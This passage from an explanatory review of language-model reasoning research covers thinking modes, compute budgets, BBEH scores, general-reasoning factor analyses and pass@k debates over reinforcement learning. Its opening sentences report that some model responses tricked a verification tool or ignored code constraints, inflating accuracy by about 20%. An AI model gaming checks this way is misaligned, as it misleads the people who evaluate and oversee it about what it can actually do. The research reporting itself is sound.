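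Automatic checking also overstated how well models did on this task. Some responses tricked the verification tool or ignored constraints in the surrounding code. When the researchers excluded these responses, accuracy fell by about 20%.

Character-level tasks show the opposite effect. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tests models on counting letters, finding the longest of several strings and recognising palindromes. The researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B on the palindrome task with its thinking mode on and off, and varied how many solved examples came before each question.

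| Solved examples | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking raised the score when the model was given no examples, but lowered it by about seven or eight points when it was given one or four. Luck can't explain the result for four examples. The reported odds ratio of 27.5 implies that the model judged 55 of the 800 strings correctly only with thinking off, and two correctly only with thinking on. Failed extraction isn't the cause either, because the scoring program could read every answer.

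Almost all the extra mistakes came from Qwen3.6-27B failing to recognise real palindromes. Its accuracy on palindromes fell from 91% to 77%, but stayed almost perfect on other strings. Larni and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can interfere with a decision the model already makes well. Alternatively, the solved examples, which gave only the answers, may have encouraged the model to think too briefly. That would explain why thinking helped when there were no examples, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

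Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same in both modes on four of the character-level tasks, but its scores were already close to the maximum, so thinking had little room to help. Larni and colleagues also point out that switching modes changes the conversation format and response length, so even a comparison within one model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Recognising palindromes is a symbolic task, one of the kinds that gained most in the 2024 meta-analysis, so the kind of task is only a rough guide to how much thinking helps. How well the model can do the task without thinking also matters. Qwen3.6-27B could already recognise most palindromes without thinking, while Qwen3-32B rarely succeeded at formal specification without it.

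Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when a question contains distracting information. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. One asks how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but adds irrelevant information about probabilities. Claude models were more easily distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but relied too much on a question's resemblance to familiar problems. Because the researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, the results don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy in normal use.

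BBEH probably includes both tasks where longer reasoning helps and tasks where it hurts. Its counting and arithmetic tasks need many steps, while o3-mini and R1 both did worse than GPT-4o at judging sarcasm. But these models also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so the losses may not come from longer reasoning.

### What happens at equal budgets?

A model that writes ten times as much uses much more computation, and a fair test of two methods might give both the same amount. Seddik and Fard's BBEH results allow a rough comparison of computation, which is approximately proportional to the length of a response times the number of parameters the model uses per token.

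By this measure, Skywork-OR1 used almost four times as much computation as Llama 3.3 70B for a typical response, and the two had nearly the same average accuracy. GPT-OSS wrote even longer responses, but it uses only about 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token, so it used about half as much computation as Llama 3.3 70B. Its score was only about one point lower. These estimates rely on median lengths in characters and leave out the computation needed to read the question. Still, they show that a long response from a small model can take less computation than a short one from a large model.

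The reasoning models also used much of that computation on responses that scored zero. A higher length limit would have increased the computation they used, but it might have increased their accuracy by a larger proportion.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Wenjie Ma and colleagues tested a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 with and without thinking at the same length. To skip the thinking, they filled in the model's reasoning section with a short statement that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its written solution. With a limit of 700 tokens, it solved 51.3% of the problems from a 2023 American school maths competition without thinking, compared with 28.9% when it thought first.

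The advantage was greatest at low token limits like this one. A reasoning model often needs thousands of tokens for a competition problem, so with only 700 it has to answer before its reasoning is complete. When the model skipped the thinking section, it could still write out the steps of its solution, so the experiment compares a short explanation with an interrupted long one. The result shows that a long chain of thought is a poor use of a small token budget. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's training is useless, because the model had that training in both cases.

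Giving a model more attempts is another way to use extra computation. On LiveFMBench, models were on average twice as likely to succeed at least once in five attempts as in one, and three times as likely in 32 attempts. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's success rate over five attempts more than quadrupled. For a model like this, thinking could be the better use of computation even if it made each response many times longer. This comparison is rough because it sets one model's gain from thinking against the average gain across models from extra attempts.

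Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A verification tool does this for formal specifications, but most BBEH tasks have no similar tool, and there is no answer key outside a test.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training raised scores on some maths and science benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. This suggests that reasoning training is very valuable to developers. But the estimate doesn't control for response length, so part of the gain comes from using more computation on each question.

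No published result described here compares both kinds of model on the full BBEH with equal computation. Part of o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o probably comes from longer responses. But letting GPT-4o write for longer would not necessarily have closed the gap, because it might have repeated itself or carried its mistakes forward instead of checking them.

### When reasoning can't be switched off

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off is becoming harder for the strongest systems. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Lei and colleagues had already run into this problem with Gemini 3 Flash, whose lowest setting was minimal thinking rather than none.

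Testers can ask such models for a direct answer but can't be sure of getting one. To force one, they need an interface that lets them write the start of the model's reply, which not every developer offers. Otherwise, they can only compare low reasoning effort with high, which shows how much additional reasoning helps but not how well the model would do with none.

A small difference between effort levels could therefore mean either that the questions need little reasoning or that the model already reasons enough at the lowest setting. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could still run the comparison internally if they kept a version of the model from before its reasoning training, as DeepSeek did with V3's base model and R1.

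Open models with a thinking switch are the best alternative for other researchers. Google DeepMind ran all its BBEH tests of Gemma 4 with thinking on. Rerunning Gemma 4 31B with thinking off, and then with forced answers, would show how much of its 74.4% depends on long reasoning and how much on any written steps at all. Researchers would need to set the length limit high enough for nearly every response to finish, and to report the share of failed answer extractions alongside each score.

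## Does the gap show better reasoning in general?

On BBEH, o3-mini beat GPT-4o on a wide range of tasks, from counting objects to recommending films, but not at judging sarcasm, humour or causes. Researchers offer three explanations for such results: reasoning training may improve reasoning broadly, improve formal problem-solving and little else, or help a model use its existing abilities more reliably. These explanations overlap, and there is some evidence for each.

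### What "general reasoning" could mean

General reasoning could be a single ability that a model uses on every task. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed something like this for people in 1904, because pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. If models have such an ability, their scores on different tasks should correlate, and training that improves one kind of reasoning should improve the rest.

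Reasoning could also be a collection of separate skills. Kazemi and colleagues describe BBEH as a test of many distinct skills. If the skills are separate, models should have different strengths, and training should improve some tasks without affecting others. The BBEH scores show some of this. DeepSeek R1 beat o3-mini by 22.5 points on BoardgameQA, which tests deduction, but scored zero on Temporal Sequences, where o3-mini scored 68.5%.

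A third meaning is evenness, or being at least passable at everything. The harmonic mean rewards this, so dividing it by a model's average accuracy gives a rough measure of evenness, near 1 if the model scores the same on every task. The ratio is 0.83 for o3-mini, 0.41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for R1. By this measure, o3-mini was a much more general reasoner than GPT-4o, and R1 was a less general one.

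How even a model's scores are across tasks depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. A benchmark maker could lower every model's harmonic mean by adding one nearly impossible task. R1's harmonic mean is also low partly because the model ran out of usable output length on some tasks.

### Why correlated scores don't prove a single ability

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains.

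In 2023, David Ilić found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in language models' scores on public leaderboards, one of which covered 1,232 models. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues got a similar result in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). Their first component explained about 80% of the variation and was close to an overall average. The second and third components together explained about 17 percentage points more, and the second gave most weight to maths and programming. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023, preferred three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

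A high percentage for the first component is easy to get. If every pair of m tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

With four tests and a correlation of 0.8, the share is 85%. The correlation may come from differences in model size and training data, since larger models trained on more data tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age.

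The BBEH scores show how misleading a high correlation can be. Across the nine general-purpose models in the main results of Kazemi and colleagues, a model's average on the six tasks where o3-mini gained least over GPT-4o has a correlation of 0.94 with its average on the other 17. A straight line fitted to these nine models predicts that o3-mini, which averaged 33% on the six tasks, would average about 20% on the other 17, but it averaged 62%.

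The choice of tasks exaggerates this difference, but R1, which was not used to choose the tasks, also averaged 36% on the other 17, where the line predicts 20%. Scores on the two groups of tasks rose together in earlier models but diverged in models trained to reason at length. The three factor analyses predate o1, so they could not have detected this divergence.

A single overall score also doesn't show where a model improved. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4o scores 129 and o3-mini 141. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from April 2025, scores 138, and its uncertainty range overlaps with o3-mini's. GPT-4.1 therefore made up most of the difference without special reasoning training, but the index doesn't show whether it improved at the same things as o3-mini.

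### Does practice in maths or puzzles help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that reasoning training can improve a model broadly if it uses reinforcement learning. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in different ways. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to reproduce correct solutions that a larger Qwen model had written in thinking mode.

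Average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 28% to 54% with reinforcement learning and to 50% with supervised fine-tuning. The two methods' results differed much more outside maths.

| Test | Subject | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
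| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented facts | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement learning on maths improved all eight scores, which is good evidence that its benefits can extend beyond maths. But ACPBench accounted for two thirds of the total gain on the first four tests. Scores on the other three rose by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 26 points in maths.

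The ACPBench gain may not come mainly from better planning. A third version, trained on solutions written without thinking, reached 69.3%. If such different kinds of training have nearly the same effect, the base model may have been failing to give answers in the expected form. The same could be true of CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%.

Learning the answer format can account for a lot of the improvement from a short training run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separated gains in formatting from gains in reasoning by also scoring answers leniently, counting correct answers even if they were in the wrong format. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger effect from formatting.

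Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in maths had not improved elsewhere. Again, models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside maths than those trained on written solutions, possibly because reinforcement learning changes a model less. On a word problem about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's solution had a different rank in the base model's predictions, compared with 390 for the model trained on written solutions. The latter's solution was probably longer, which would explain part of the difference.

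*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* found a similar trade-off in chemistry and physics. Limiting how far fine-tuning moved a model from its starting point preserved more of its general ability but left it with somewhat less specialist skill. These results may help explain why the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output did so poorly on BBEH, although it also often hit the length limit.

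Training on puzzles can help with maths too. *ReSyn* used a language model to write 418 small programs, each of which generates puzzles of one kind and checks the answers. One asks for the route across a grid of numbers with the smallest total, moving only right or down. *ReSyn* then used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 16,000 of these puzzles.

| Test | Before training | After training |
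|---|---|---|
| BBH | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BBEH | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The training included no maths datasets, yet the model made about half as many mistakes on GSM8K. The BBEH result is much less convincing, because always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%, only 1.2 points less than the trained model.

The puzzles also had some connection to BBH, because the researchers chose topics by showing a language model one problem from each BBH task and asking it for keywords. The keywords don't reveal answers, but they could have led to puzzles that require the same skills. Giving the original model three worked examples raised its BBH score to just over 70%, an increase about half as large as the one from training. Some of what the model learned in training may therefore have been how to approach the questions.

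### Are the gains limited to formal problems?

Kazemi and colleagues take the narrower view that reasoning models have improved mainly on formal problems. The BBEH scores largely support this, but they don't test the further claim that complex real-world problems usually depend on softer skills.

Unreliable answer keys could hide a real improvement in softer skills. This is a serious problem for the BBEH questions on causation, but less of a problem for humour, because GPT-4o became much better at choosing captions after training on the public's preferences. A model can't easily work out those preferences by reasoning for longer.

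Results on social reasoning are mixed. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the two theory-of-mind benchmarks mentioned earlier. But Yuling Gu and colleagues found a large difference between models in *SimpleToM* (2024), which uses short stories with clear answers. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to a supermarket till. The questions ask whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

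GPT-4o correctly answered about 96% of the questions about what people knew, but only 50% of those about predicting their behaviour and 15% of those about judging it. The reasoning-specialised o1-preview scored 84% on predicting behaviour and 60% on judging it, a large gain on a task unrelated to maths or programming.

GPT-4o also did much better with help. It got over 90% right on both kinds of question when Gu and colleagues reminded it of its own answer about what the person knew and guided it through the steps. It had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it unprompted. o1-preview's gain is evidence that reasoning models improve on more than formal problems, but it also fits the view that their training brings out abilities a model already has.

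A good test of causal reasoning is harder to design. If a question writer gives all the relevant rules and probabilities, the answer is certain, but the question is close to a formal logic problem. If the writer leaves them out, the question is more like most everyday disputes about blame, and people disagree about the answer. A gain on the first kind of question would not show that a model had become better at the second.

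### Did the base model already have the ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Their main evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a question on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

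pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two questions. Before training, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second.

| Attempts per question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on maths, programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but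 lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely got right. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a random program would almost never pass all the tests.

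*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small model failed before training and solved after it. The original model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. But its average success rate on a single sampled attempt was 23.5%, so these problems are a weak test of whether training can create a new ability.

A base model can even get much of the improvement without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites parts of a base model's answer, favouring versions that the model itself gives a high probability. On maths, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning when giving a single final answer, and it sometimes did better on other subjects. It uses more computation for each answer.

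Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Huan and colleagues found that the gains from training on written solutions transferred poorly beyond maths. Both results can hold, because a model can learn new ways to solve maths problems from a stronger one and still get worse at other tasks.

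Even if Yue and colleagues are right that the model could already have found the answers eventually, a rise in first-attempt accuracy from 17.5% to 45% is useful. Someone who asks a model a question usually wants one answer, and can't pick the correct one out of 256 without a way to check them.

### Evidence that training can add new ability

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems during training and found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

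Their explanation is that most ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, so it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It also makes the model's answers more alike, which reduces its chance of finding a rare solution to another problem.

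Chen and colleagues tested this by concentrating training on problems the model rarely or never solved. They gave wrong answers a negative score, so the model learned to avoid them even when all eight attempts at a problem failed. The table compares the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same seven-billion-parameter base model.

| Test | Attempts | Base model | Ordinary training | Training on rarely solved problems |
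|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The change of focus removed the loss at 256 attempts while keeping most of the gain at one attempt. AIME has only 30 problems, so the apparently large gain there is three problems, from 16 solved by the base model to 19 after the adjusted training. Chance also affects which problems count as unsolvable, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

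Help from a stronger model has a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model could barely solve or had just failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's written solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three maths tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the new solutions came from the stronger model, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found them alone.

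Longer training may also help. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. They found tasks that the trained model could solve but the original could not, however many attempts they gave it. The original had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not an ordinary base model.

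Training models to use tools gives some further evidence. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches, one after the other, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. The model had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

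On 100 questions that required searches in a particular order, the trained model solved five that the original could not and failed one that the original had solved. The result was the same on 100 questions whose searches could happen in either order. Across both sets, that makes ten gains and two losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. On 100 maths problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. The model got better at using search results, but the improvement did not carry over to maths.

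Researchers have also looked inside models for new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, whose association with reasoning was negligible early in training and grew steadily. This suggests that training does more than strengthen existing patterns. But a new internal feature doesn't necessarily let a model solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

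### When does improving old skills create a new one?

Reinforcement learning can make a long problem solvable just by making each step more reliable, which is how *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains gains on previously unsolvable problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem in 0.08% of attempts and has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will solve the problem in 12% of attempts and almost certainly at least once in 256.

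Measured by pass@256, this model has gained a new ability, although it has only become better at steps it could already do. Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new therefore depends on whether "new" refers to the steps or to the problems a model can solve with them.

The model must also be able to combine the steps, and studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it can, if the model has first learned the separate skills. The task was to combine facts from the prompt with facts learned in training, and the model trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead over the version without it as the number of attempts grew. When the model had already been trained on the combined task, the lead disappeared by 32 attempts.

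*Select and Improve* (2026) found that knowing the separate skills was not enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. The task was to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Training on longer chains helped models solve chains of three to five problems if they had already seen two-part examples, but not if they had seen only single problems.

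*OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths problems that tests how far models can extend a skill, found similar limits. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

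*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model is to solving a task. Training makes the model more reliable on tasks it already often solves, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and far less training than a leading developer would use. They also compared each model with its own base model, whereas GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than reasoning training. The BBEH gap therefore can't show how much of o3-mini's ability was new.

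Researchers could test this more directly by running DeepSeek-V3's base model and R1 on BBEH with several hundred attempts per question. Temporal Sequences would suit this test because random guesses are almost never right. A score of zero with one attempt per question is weak evidence that a model can't solve the task. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of the 200 questions, it would get them all wrong 13% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it would solve about 92% of them at least once.
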